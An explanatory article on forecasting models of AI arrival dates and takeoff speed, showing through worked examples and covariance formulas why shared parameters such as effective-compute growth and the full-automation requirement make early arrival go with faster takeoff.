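# Shared parameters that couple AI timeline and takeoff forecasts

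## Arrival dates, takeoff speed and the models that forecast both

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence usually concern two quantities. The arrival date, or timeline, is when AI reaches a stated milestone, such as the ability to do every cognitive task people now do. The takeoff duration is the time between two stated milestones, such as AI that can do a fifth of those tasks and AI that can do all of them. A short duration is called a fast takeoff. Since 2023, a handful of researchers have built computer models that forecast both quantities from one set of inputs. In these models, the simulated futures in which advanced AI arrives early also tend to have faster takeoffs. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, found that takeoff was faster, on average, when full automation was easier to reach. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,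 reported the same tendency for its own model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build that model, added that he was not sure the correlation holds in reality.

Arrival dates and takeoff speeds mean little without defined milestones. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 or 2116, depending on which definition of human-level AI the question used. Definitions of "takeoff" also differ. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the word for the period from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level, whereas Davidson uses it mainly for the period leading up to human-level AI.

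Most of the models measure progress towards their milestones in effective compute, which is the physical compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer of them. If a company trains its next system on ten times as many chips for the same length of time, with software that is ten times as efficient, its effective compute grows 100-fold. Forecasters usually express such growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so the chips and the software each contribute one OOM in this example. Davidson splits effective compute further, into software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent on the largest training run. Since the three multiply together, their growth rates add.

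Effective compute is a simplification. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper behind an economic model by the research group Epoch AI, lists among its limitations that effective compute leaves out the quantity and quality of data and treats all algorithmic progress as one-dimensional. Using effective compute to measure capability is also circular, because a researcher must decide what counts as equal performance before calling one algorithm ten times as efficient as another. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) make this point about their own model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and call the idea of a single compute number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

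### The research feedback loop

In these models, effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do. Some of those tasks are part of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and designing chips. As AI takes them over, research speeds up, software improves sooner, and effective compute grows faster than it would with human researchers alone. The next system can then do a larger share of the research, and the cycle repeats. Cotra's model, the oldest of those described below, lacks this feedback loop, but the later ones have some version of it.

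Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a rough idea of how much partial automation speeds up work. If AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time, and the human staff move to what is left, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating 20% of the work gives a speed-up of 1.25, automating half gives 2, and automating 90% gives 10, so most of the acceleration comes late in the process of automation. AI research also needs chips for experiments, and if a laboratory's staff suddenly worked ten times as fast, many of them would be left waiting for computers.

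Diminishing returns also slow the loop. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain in software efficiency tends to take more effort than the last. In what economists call semi-endogenous growth models, constant research effort yields slower and slower progress. If AI permanently doubled research effort, software would at first improve twice as fast, but researchers would also reach the harder ideas sooner, and the advantage would wear off. The AI 2027 timeline model implicitly treated a permanent doubling of research effort as a permanent doubling of the growth rate, an error its forecasters found after publication and corrected in their next model. Whether the loop can keep accelerating on software improvements alone depends on whether each gain adds enough AI research effort to offset the greater difficulty of the next.

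Nobody knows the right value for most of the inputs, such as how much compute full automation takes, how steeply ideas get harder to find and how fast spending will grow. Modellers therefore give each input a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a value for every input, runs the model, records the result and repeats the process with fresh draws. The analysis of Davidson's model uses 10,000 such samples, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Each run in which full automation occurs yields an arrival date and a takeoff duration, which can be plotted as one point. A correlation between the two forecasts appears as a tilt in the cloud of points. The spread comes from the modeller's uncertainty about the inputs, not from observations, so the tilt expresses a conditional belief. Someone who held these views and then learned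 that AI had arrived early should expect a faster takeoff. Modellers can also add correlation directly by drawing two inputs jointly. The AI Futures Model does this for the inputs that govern how quickly AI improves at coding and at choosing experiments.

### The models and their lineage

The oldest approach starts from the human brain. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg dated human-level AI by the number of operations per second that the brain performs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. Davidson describes the core of Cotra's model in a post on his draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The model starts with a probability distribution over the compute that training would require with 2020 algorithms, including some probability that no amount would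 be enough. Better algorithms then lower that requirement at a steady rate, while cheaper hardware and bigger budgets increase the size of the largest training run. AI arrives when the largest run meets the requirement. If training would have taken 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and algorithms have since become 1,000 times as efficient, a run of 10^31 FLOP is enough. The output is a range of dates for a single milestone, "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. AI does none of the research in this model, and there is no earlier milestone from which to time a takeoff.

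Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's distribution and added the feedback loop from AI to AI research. In his Full Takeoff Model of 2023, software and hardware improve in response to research spending, with diminishing returns, and AI starts to do part of the research well before it can do all of it. Two inputs describe how hard automation is. The full-automation requirement (Davidson's "AGI training requirements") is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. The automation gap (his "effective FLOP gap") is the ratio between that requirement and the effective compute needed for 20% of the tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson picked 20% because a few one-off successes such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, while at 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition. Other inputs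 include the growth of investment, the returns to research and the bottlenecks from tasks that AI cannot yet do. The model produces year-by-year paths for software, hardware, training budgets and world output, which give the dates at which AI could "readily automate" 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that firms could profitably change their workflows within a year if they made it a priority, and "automate" means that there are enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the work. Takeoff duration is then roughly the automation gap in orders of magnitude, divided by the average number of orders of magnitude that effective compute grows per year while crossing it.

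Epoch AI, which had written the code for Davidson's model, published GATE in March 2025. GATE has the same origins as that model but draws more on economics. One module turns investment into effective compute, another turns effective compute into automated tasks, and a third turns automated tasks into economic output, part of which is reinvested in chips and research. AI therefore makes the economy richer, which allows more spending on AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to save and invest at each moment to maximise the present value of consumption, so the model calculates spending on AI rather than taking it as an input. GATE also separates the compute for training a system from the compute for running it, and lets one substitute for the other within limits. In a worked example in *GATE*, a system trained with 10^30 FLOP and allowed 100 times the usual running compute on hard tasks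 performs like one trained with 10^31. The inputs include the requirement for full automation, the returns to research and the cost of expanding chip production quickly. The outputs are paths for growth, consumption, investment and the share of labour tasks that AI can do, from which a user can read off when that share reaches a given level. Epoch AI presents these as forecasts conditional on the user's inputs, not as its own predictions.

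The forecasts for AI 2027, a scenario of the near future published in April 2025, relied on benchmarks rather than comparisons with the brain, and used separate models for the timeline and the takeoff. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive. With 5% of its compute, a company could run 30 such AI agents for every human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. One method extrapolates the time horizon defined by the AI evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The inputs are the current horizon, the time it takes to double, and a guess at the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The other method starts from the date when AI tops out on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems,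 and adds time to develop what such a system would still lack, such as skill with very large codebases. The takeoff model starts at the superhuman coder and follows a series of milestones to superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then divided by the factor by which AI speeds up the work. *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a "superintelligent" one would take 19 years of human-only work. The speed-up is 25 at the start of the step and 250 at the end, so the step would take between one and nine months.

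The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both with a single set of formulas covering three stages. Stage 1 ends with the Automated Coder (AC), which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In the original version, the forecaster guesses what time horizon an AC would have, and the model converts the guess into a level of effective compute. The arrival date then depends on the growth of chips and staff, on how much AI already helps research, and on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. Stage 2 runs from the AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which makes human researchers obsolete. At the start of this stage, AI still lacks research taste, meaning skill at choosing, designing and interpreting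 experiments as distinct from coding them. Stage 3 runs from the SAR to superintelligence (ASI), which the model's builders place twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This stage is fast if the taste of AI researchers improves more quickly than ideas get harder to find. The model also dates a milestone within this stage, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which at least matches the best human experts at virtually everything. The model's builders call their translation from research ability to general ability very rough, and Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who expect advanced AI to come late usually deny that the step from SAR to TED-AI is just one more research milestone. The model leaves out automated hardware research and the wider economy, both of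 which Davidson included.

The AI Futures Project has revised the model several times in 2026. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two ways to estimate the effective compute an AC requires. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up coding, and the other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Each forecaster decides how much weight to give these and the time horizon. Lifland and colleagues also began to simulate training runs, because a better algorithm improves an AI's abilities only once someone trains a system with it. They stated that their dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. METR then estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The August version had assigned very little probability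 to an effect that large. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in November by keeping the input distributions unchanged and using only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate, as a stopgap while they looked for what had gone wrong.

Thomas Kwa found the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, too complex and far too sensitive to assumptions about the time horizon. In February 2026 he presented an eight-parameter alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its inputs are present estimates of the rate of software improvement and the automated share of AI research and development, the returns to labour and compute, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and projections of staff and chips. Kwa samples the uncertain inputs independently. The model outputs the automated share for each year,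 which follows an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%, so Kwa forecasts when it will reach 99%. He does not model research taste separately, and he offers the result only as a timelines forecast because he uses "takeoff" to mean what happens after the superhuman AI researcher. In Davidson's usage, however, the model does include a takeoff, because every run traces the climb from partly to almost fully automated research. One of the eight parameters, the "automation velocity", sets how much effective compute must grow to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%.

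## How one parameter can move both forecasts

Three parameters, rather than Kwa's eight, are enough to make early arrival and fast takeoff go together. In a three-parameter model, full automation lies *R* OOMs of effective compute beyond today's largest training run, partial automation lies *G* OOMs before full automation, and effective compute grows by *g* OOMs a year. Full automation then arrives in *R*/*g* years, and the takeoff, from partial to full automation, lasts *G*/*g* years. *G* is Davidson's automation gap, and *R* is his full-automation requirement measured as a distance from the present. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide deck on his framework, gives central figures of 3.5 OOMs for the gap and 1.3 OOMs a year for growth, which imply a takeoff of about three years.

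If *R* = 8, *G* = 4 and effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, partial automation is 8 years away and full automation is 16, so the takeoff lasts 8 years. If growth is twice as fast, full automation is 8 years away and the takeoff lasts 4. A forecaster who was unsure only about *g* would have two perfectly correlated forecasts, because the takeoff takes up the second half of the time until full automation at any growth rate.

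If *G* stays at 4 and *g* at 0.5, but full automation is closer, at *R* = 6, it arrives in 12 years instead of 16. The takeoff still lasts 8 years but starts sooner, since partial automation is now 4 years away. Growth is therefore the only shared parameter in this small model, because *R* affects only the arrival date and *G* affects only the takeoff. Yet when Davidson varied the inputs of his own model one at a time, he ranked the full-automation requirement as the most important for takeoff speed, ahead of the gap. Something in his larger model must therefore link the distance to full automation with the length of the takeoff.

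### Why the distance to full automation affects the takeoff

Part of the connection is that *G* cannot exceed *R* if nobody has yet trained AI capable of partial automation, because the whole gap is then still ahead. Suppose a forecaster thinks that *R* is equally likely to be 3 or 9 OOMs, that *G* is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6, and that the two are independent. Two of the six combinations are impossible, because a gap of 4 or 6 OOMs does not fit into 3. If the forecaster keeps *R* in those cases and redraws *G* until it fits, *G* is always 2 when *R* is 3 and averages 4 when *R* is 9. At half an OOM a year, full automation comes either after 6 years, with a 4-year takeoff, or after 18 years, with a takeoff that averages 8 years.

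Davidson's simulation does something similar. Whenever a draw implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy, or more than 5% of research and development, the program redrew every input except the full-automation requirement, which lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. In setting out the strongest case for a slow takeoff, he suggests that the gap should set a minimum for the requirement, instead of the requirement setting a maximum for the gap. In the example above, that means keeping *G* and redrawing *R*, which leaves the average gap at 4 OOMs and raises the average distance from 6 OOMs to 8. Either method makes short distances go with small gaps, but redrawing *G* shortens the takeoffs, whereas redrawing *R* delays arrival.

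The distance also matters if growth slows down. Ignoring help from AI in research, Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, while developers put a rising share of the world's AI chips into the largest training run, and by about 0.4 once that share could rise no further. Suppose the fast phase lasts seven years, enough for 4.9 OOMs, and the gap is 2 OOMs. If *R* = 5, partial automation comes after 4.3 years and full automation after 7.25, so the takeoff lasts about 3 years, nearly all of it in the fast phase. If *R* = 9, partial automation comes after 12.25 years and full automation after 17.25, so the same 2 OOMs take 5 years at the slower rate.

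Raising *R* lengthens the takeoff only when it moves part of the gap past the slowdown. Each OOM moved adds about 1.1 years (1/0.4 minus 1/0.7). Between *R* = 7 and *R* = 9, the whole gap already lies beyond the slowdown, so the duration does not change. If growth instead sped up over the years for reasons unrelated to AI's own progress, a more distant milestone would come with a shorter takeoff.

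A test of the AI Futures Model showed the same effect. In the discussion below *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a reader reported that making each doubling of the time horizon harder lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. The reader found this odd because the input that sets the difficulty of doublings belongs to the model's first stage, before the Automated Coder. One of the model's builders suspected that the takeoff was slower only because it began later, when an AI company's chips and staff would be growing more slowly. To check, the builder delayed the Automated Coder to around the start of 2040 in two ways, once by making the doublings harder and once by lengthening the present doubling time. In both runs, superintelligence came four years and two months after the Automated Coder. The builder added that a higher compute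 requirement also makes the automation of coding more gradual in the model, but guessed that the slower growth of compute mattered more.

### Adding up the effects

A forecaster is usually unsure about all the inputs at once. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard formula for this situation, because laboratories often calculate several results from the same instrument readings. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, or JCGM (2011), gives it in matrix form in a supplement to its guide on measurement uncertainty, and the University of Reading's *Evaluating error correlation* writes out the part that comes from shared inputs as a sum. Call the arrival time *A*, the takeoff duration *D* and the inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. To a first approximation,

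Cov(*A*, *D*) ≈ Σᵢ *aᵢ* *dᵢ* Var(*xᵢ*) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *aᵢ* *dⱼ* Cov(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

The covariance on the left is positive if later arrivals tend to go with longer takeoffs. On the right, *aᵢ* is the change in arrival date, in years, when the input *xᵢ* rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed, and *dᵢ* is the corresponding change in takeoff duration. The variance, Var(*xᵢ*), measures how unsure the forecaster is about that input. It is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical error.

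The first sum has one term for each input. The term is positive if the input moves arrival and duration in the same direction, negative if it moves them in opposite directions, and zero if it moves only one of them or if the forecaster knows the input's value exactly. The second sum has terms for pairs of different inputs. A pair contributes to the covariance if one input moves the arrival date, the other moves the duration, and the forecaster expects the two inputs to be correlated.

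Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations of *A* and *D* gives their correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The University of Reading illustrates the method with a rolling average of three readings. Neighbouring averages share two readings, and an error in either shifts both averages by a third of its size. If all the readings are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the shared readings alone give the two averages a correlation of two-thirds.

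In the small model with *R* = 8, *G* = 4 and *g* = 0.5, an extra OOM of distance only delays arrival, by two years, and an extra OOM of gap only lengthens the takeoff, also by two years. Raising growth by 0.1 OOMs a year affects both forecasts, bringing arrival forward by about 3.2 years and shortening the takeoff by about 1.6 under the formula's linear approximation. Suppose the three parameters are independent, and the forecaster's standard deviations are 2 OOMs for *R*, 1 OOM for *G* and 0.1 OOMs a year for *g*. Only growth contributes to the covariance, which is 3.2 × 1.6, or about 5.1. With the uncertainty about *R* and *G* included, the standard deviations of arrival and takeoff duration are about 5.1 and 2.6 years, so the correlation is 0.39.

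The straight-line approximation gets worse as the uncertainty widens. If growth fell from 0.5 to 0.25, arrival would move from 16 years to 32, but if growth rose to 0.75, arrival would come only about 5 years sooner. The approximation gives a change of 8 years in both cases. Taking logarithms removes the problem in this model, because log arrival is log *R* − log *g* and log duration is log *G* − log *g*. If the inputs are independent, the covariance of the two logarithms is exactly the variance of log *g*. Larger models have no such shortcut, which is one reason to run Monte Carlo simulations. Two quantities can also have zero correlation and still be informative about each other. JCGM gives an example of two uncorrelated quantities in which the first has an 18% chance of exceeding 1, but a 26% chance once the second is known to exceed 2.

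### Three sources of correlation

A **shared parameter** affects both forecasts and appears in the first sum. Growth is the simplest example. The distance to full automation is another if growth slows partway across the gap. A shared parameter can also move the forecasts in opposite directions. The small model leaves out the help that partly automated AI gives to research. Suppose this help raises growth from 0.5 to 1 OOM a year as soon as partial automation arrives. With *R* = 8 and *G* = 4, full automation comes after 12 years and the takeoff lasts 4. If the gap is 6 OOMs instead, the help begins four years earlier, so full automation comes after 10 years, although the takeoff lasts 6. The gap therefore contributes negatively to the covariance. The post *gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* makes the general point that, for any given difficulty of full automation, a more gradual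 takeoff means an earlier arrival.

**Dependence between inputs** appears in the second sum and can link the two forecasts even when no single input affects both. If a forecaster believes that *R* and *G* tend to be large together, a long wait will tend to come with a long takeoff, even though *R* affects only the wait and *G* only the takeoff. For the forecaster whose correlation between arrival and duration was 0.39, giving *R* and *G* a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 0.70.

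Davidson built several such links into his simulation. He gave the full-automation requirement a medium positive correlation with the gap, because if full automation needs a kind of training that takes a great deal of compute, a fifth of all tasks may well need much less. He gave it a medium negative correlation with the growth of investment, because spending can grow quickly from a low base. Both links make early arrival go with fast takeoff. He also strongly correlated the growth of spending in different areas of AI. He later thought he had probably made the correlations too strong and so exaggerated the extreme outcomes.

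The way inputs are paired can greatly change the length of takeoff. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* combines a gap of 1 OOM with growth of 2 OOMs a year in its aggressive case, which gives a takeoff of half a year. Its conservative case combines a gap of 8 OOMs with growth of 0.5 OOMs a year, which gives 16 years. Swapping the growth rates would change these to 2 years and 4 years.

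A modeller who links inputs is stating a belief about the world. The belief may be right, but the link then produces part of the correlation between the forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges two sources of this correlation. Some parameters strengthen the effects of automation both before and after full coding automation, and the model also imposes a link between coding and research taste. Such links also matter to anyone moving the sliders on a model's web page. Changing one input while the rest stay fixed shows how the equations behave, but a real discovery, such as a new training method, would often be a reason to change several inputs at once.

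A shared milestone can make the two forecasts correlate without any common cause, because the date of full automation is both the arrival date and the end of the takeoff. If partial automation is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) away and progress stays at half an OOM a year, cutting the gap between partial and full automation from 4 OOMs to 2 moves arrival from 16 years away to 12 and shortens the takeoff from 8 years to 4.

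### Why the correlation differs between forecasters

The correlation depends on both the equations and how unsure the forecaster is about each input, because the formula multiplies each effect by a variance. The forecasters below all use the small model with the same central values, so each has a best guess of 16 years to full automation and 8 years of takeoff.

| Forecaster | Standard deviation of *R* | Standard deviation of *G* | Standard deviation of *g* | Correlation of arrival and duration |
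|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Same, but links *R* and *G* | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Surer about the distances | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Surer about growth | 2 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

For the forecaster who is more certain about the distances, the two forecasts have the same covariance as in the original example, but their correlation is nearly twice as high because less of the spread in each forecast comes from inputs that affect only that forecast. For the forecaster who is more certain about growth, the two forecasts are almost uncorrelated.

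In a larger model, one very uncertain input can outweigh the rest. In his note for METR, Kwa complained that a single parameter of the AI Futures Model, which controls whether time horizons grow superexponentially, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. If a forecaster takes that whole range seriously, their arrival date depends largely on one guess. The correlation between arrival date and takeoff then depends heavily on how much the same guess changes the takeoff forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo each run the model with their own parameter values, so even its builders may get different correlations.

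These correlations express beliefs, because there is no record of past AI takeoffs in which to count how often the early ones were fast. JCGM treats probability in measurement the same way. The distributions that go into its Monte Carlo method describe a "state of knowledge" about quantities that each have essentially one true value, and the method does not simulate a random physical process. A laboratory can base many of its distributions on repeated readings. In the AI Futures Model, according to its builders, only some of the parameter values rest on data, and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Running the simulation another 10,000 times would show more precisely what those guesses imply, but would give no further evidence that they are right.

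New information can therefore remove a correlation without any change in the world. If the forecaster in the original example learned that effective compute would grow by exactly 0.5 OOMs a year, the best guesses would stay at 16 years and 8 years, but the correlation would fall from 0.39 to zero, because the forecaster would be uncertain only about *R* and *G*, which they consider independent.

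## The compute required for full automation

In the small model, *R* is the distance from today's largest training run to the full-automation requirement, the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson measures this requirement using 2020 algorithms, as the amount of compute with which experts in 2020 could have trained such AI, given two to five years to experiment with that much compute and design the training run. The AI may be one system or many working together, and it has to perform every task as well as a human professional. The requirement doesn't include the chips for running enough copies to replace the human workforce.

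With a fixed base year, the training compute requirement stays constant while training runs grow towards it. If software is ten times as efficient as in 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^27. The requirement still depends on how long the AI may think about each task, because compute used to run the AI can replace some training compute, as it does in GATE. Davidson guessed that this substitution could shrink the required training run by one to three orders of magnitude, and including it in his model brought full automation forward by about five years.

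### How the human brain led to 10^36 FLOP

The distribution Davidson used began with Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra considered six hypotheses about what training such a system might resemble. Three assume a neural network that runs on roughly as much compute as the brain. The other three start from the computation in animal brains over all of evolution, the amount of information in the human genome, and one person's learning over a lifetime.

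For the neural networks, Cotra multiplied the compute for each second of thinking, the number of seconds of thinking per data point, and the number of data points. She set the compute at about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the state of network design in 2020. She assumed the network would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (adjustable numbers), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She used an empirical scaling law to estimate how many data points a network of that size would need.

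Cotra was most uncertain about the seconds per data point, which she called the effective horizon length. A system that learns from every word it predicts gets feedback about once a second, while one that learns only from how a whole project turns out may wait years. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and the median compute requirement ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on the horizon. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the horizon alone can account for nearly all of that range.

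According to Epoch AI, Cotra gave the anchors a combined probability of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Davidson moved the distribution up by one order of magnitude, because doing every cognitive task is more demanding than transforming the economy, and cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%. The resulting median was about 10^36.

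One reviewer of Davidson's report, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, distrusted comparisons between brains and artificial networks, and would not have been surprised if a network could match the brain with 1% of its synapses. That would have put the compute requirement within one order of magnitude of the systems of the time. Cotra's forecast, however, seems to have gone wrong for a different reason. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2030. A forecaster can therefore expect full automation soon without assuming that it requires little compute.

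### Where today's training runs stand

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its equivalent in 2020 compute depends on how fast software has improved since 2020. Davidson assumed about 1.3-fold a year, and Astral Codex Ten's comparison gives threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated about sixfold. The following calculations assume that each rate held from 2020 to 2026.

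| Software improvement per year | Effective compute of a Grok 4-sized run in 2026 | Distance to 10^36 | Distance to 10^31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2 × 10^27 | 8.6 OOMs | 3.6 OOMs |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^29 | 6.4 OOMs | 1.4 OOMs |
| 6-fold | 2 × 10^31 | 4.6 OOMs | already passed |

Two forecasters who agree on a requirement of 10^36 can thus disagree by four orders of magnitude about how far there is left to go. The bottom row is also hard to reconcile with a requirement of 10^31, because AI still cannot do every cognitive task. Either that requirement was too low, or gains measured on benchmarks do not fully carry over to automating every cognitive task. Davidson suspected the latter in 2023, so he assumed that software efficiency doubled every two and a half years, although most measurements at the time put the doubling time at one to two years.

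The conversion is also unreliable because an algorithm's efficiency gain depends on the scale of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new network design saves about 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. The reviewer of Davidson's earlier report used published scaling laws to study a real case, the replacement of an older type of network, the LSTM, by the transformer, and calculated that the transformer's advantage would be about 150 times larger at 10^36 FLOP than at 10^24. Three advances of that kind would put the conversion off by a factor of several million.

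If the reviewer is right, high compute requirements are overstated by more than low ones. Easy and hard versions of full automation would then be fewer years apart than one would expect from their FLOP figures, and uncertainty about the requirement would add less spread to both the timeline and takeoff forecasts.

### Why easier automation should mean a faster takeoff

Davidson gives two reasons to expect a faster takeoff if full automation takes less compute. First, as already described, the gap has to fit between today's AI and full automation. Second, takeoff would begin while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's AI chips, so developers could cross part of the gap by raising that share.

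The limit on the gap matters only if the requirement is fairly low, below about 10^35 FLOP on Davidson's figures. The largest run at the time of his report was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 11.5 OOMs short of 10^36. (His summary gives 7.5, apparently a slip.) He tightened the limit by arguing that even a 300-fold scale-up of the best AI, to 10^27 effective FLOP, would not produce a system that could readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks. That leaves at most 9 OOMs for the gap. He expected a gap of between 1 and 8 OOMs, so a requirement of 10^36 rules out none of that range. A requirement of 10^31 leaves only 4 OOMs, which was his best guess, and rules out everything above it.

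This link gets stronger once AI can readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks. Forecasters will then know roughly how much effective compute that milestone took, so every OOM added to the requirement for full automation will add an OOM to the gap between the two.

The argument about chips relies on rapid growth that cannot last. In 2023 Davidson estimated that the share of the world's AI compute used in the largest training run could still rise by three to four OOMs, and that this room would shrink to one or two OOMs by 2030. He assumed that once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, developers would triple the share every year until it reached a ceiling. A tenfold rise would then take about two years and cover half of a two-OOM gap. Davidson attributed most takeoffs of under a year to the combination of a small gap, a small starting share, and research that AI had already partly automated.

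### The share of chips after the build-up of 2024 to 2026

There is still room to scale up training runs, even though developers have bought an enormous number of chips since Davidson made his estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working stock at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 16 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 40% of its maximum, together they perform 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. A run the size of Grok 4's is about 0.25% of that, or 1% of what the same chips can do in three months. That leaves around two OOMs of room, roughly what Davidson's estimates would imply for this date.

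A single company can use only some of that room quickly. OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the working stock at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-supplied developers together probably had less than half. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI might therefore gain an OOM by putting all its chips on one run, but to gain a second it would have to take over nearly everyone else's chips.

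The leading companies' share of the world's AI compute is growing. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two developers began with 20% of the world's AI compute and kept up that pace, they would have about 80% within five years. A rising share can therefore still add to the leaders' compute growth in a takeoff that starts in the next few years, but probably not in one that starts in the mid-2030s.

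If the share stopped rising, however, growth would slow proportionally less than Davidson expected. He expected it to fall from 0.7 to 0.4 OOMs a year, a drop of more than two-fifths. The compute in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Together with software that triples in efficiency each year, this comes to about 1.2 OOMs a year. If the share stayed constant while the world's stock of chips still tripled every year, growth would fall only to about 0.95 OOMs a year, a drop of one-fifth.

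The stock of chips may not keep tripling, though. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers can no longer take over chips used by others, that spending would have to more than double annually to keep their compute growing fourfold a year. Software progress might slow too. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the growth of time horizons slows in proportion to the growth of compute. In that case, an early takeoff would still be faster than a late one, but mainly because the whole build-up would have slowed by the later date, and only in small part because of the share of chips that Davidson describes.

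Recent progress at Anthropic has also depended less on large runs than Davidson's argument implies. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread, the figure includes the later stages of training, though one commenter there points out that the largest Claude models may well exceed it. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 0.05% of the computation that the world's chips, as of the end of 2025, could do in a year. That leaves more room for growth than Davidson's argument requires, but Anthropic reached the frontier without using that room.

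### How much difference the requirement makes

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave his own probabilities for two medians. The probabilities are conditional on full automation by 2100, and he described them as still in flux.

| Takeoff shorter than | Median requirement 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
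| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

The odds roughly double in every row. That is a modest effect for a 100,000-fold cut in the requirement, which is about the difference between Cotra's one-second horizon and a one-day horizon. The arrival date is much more sensitive to the requirement. In Davidson's simulation, the same cut brings the median date of full automation forward by almost ten years but shortens the median takeoff by only 14 months.

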